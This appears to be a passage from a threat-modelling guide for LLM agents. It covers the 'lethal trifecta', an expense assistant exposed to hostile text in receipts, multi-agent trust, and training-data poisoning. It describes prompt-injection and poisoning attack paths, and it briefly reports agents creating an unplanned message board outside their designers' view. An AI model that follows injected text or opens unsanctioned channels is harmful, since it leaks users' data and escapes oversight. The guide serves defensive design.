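Once an LLM can act, the team should trace how an attack could get from any text that outsiders can influence to the most harmful action the agent can take. As a quick check, Schneider suggests asking whether the agent can read private data, take in text from untrusted sources and send information out, all in a single session. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An agent with all three abilities could leak the data, and the remedy is to remove one of them.

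The expense assistant reads private receipts, any of which could contain hostile text. But its payment tool accepts only a payee, an amount and a claim number, which leaves little room for leaking information to an outsider. If developers gave the assistant an email tool so that it could ask hotels for missing invoices, it would have access to private data, exposure to hostile text and an easy way to send information out. The team should therefore revisit the analysis even when adding a small convenience like this.

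The trifecta is a check for leaks, so it doesn't replace the scenario. An agent can pay the wrong person without revealing any private data. For agents, Microsoft recommends giving each tool only the access it needs and requiring confirmation for high-risk actions, which covers both dangers.

Bishop Fox would already use MAESTRO for an agent of this kind. A team can find many of the same attack paths with less preparation by drawing the scenario as an attack tree, and it can still go through MAESTRO's seven layers at the end to check for missed components.

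#### Several interacting agents

MAESTRO is most useful when agents can influence one another, because neither STRIDE per element nor PHANTOM-B has a step for examining that influence. The team should record which agents can give instructions to others and which can write to a store that others read. Microsoft also recommends explicitly defining the trust and permissions between agents. As a last check, Schneider uses four factors from OWASP's guide to multi-agent systems: unpredictable behaviour, autonomy, agent identity and communication between agents.

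Going through every list for every component would take too long. In Esperón's example, a user of the IriusRisk tool assigns a single LLM to four of MAESTRO's seven layers, and the tool imports the threats for each layer. Some of those threats concern training data, which a company that rents its LLM can't change. The team can do better by applying PHANTOM-B once to each type of agent and spending the remaining time on the connections.

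The team should also compare the diagram with the system's logs. OpenAI's agents created a message board that nobody had planned, so a team that reviews its diagram only when developers announce a change could miss the most important one.

#### An organisation that trains its own model

Here the training data needs as much attention as the finished product. Marshall and colleagues advise teams to assume that an attacker has already compromised both the data and its supplier. Their questions include:

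- How would the team notice that someone had poisoned the data?
- Does it train the model on material that users submit?
- Could it trace a bad record back to when it entered the data set?
- Could it return to an earlier version of the model?

In one example, a company trains a model on oil prices from a well-known website. An attacker breaks into the website and changes the prices, so the model learns from false data even though the company's own systems remain secure. An analyst who draws the website as a trusted external entity could easily miss this attack.

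The guidance dates from 2019, so a team that trains an LLM should add something newer, such as ATLAS or the Berryville Institute's risk analysis. Shostack did not write PHANTOM-B for teams that train LLMs.

If the training data describes people, the team may also need another classical method. Marshall and colleagues treat membership inference as a privacy problem and would have privacy specialists deal with it. LINDDUN already covers that threat, so an hour spent using LINDDUN could be more useful to this team than an hour on another list of attacks on AI.
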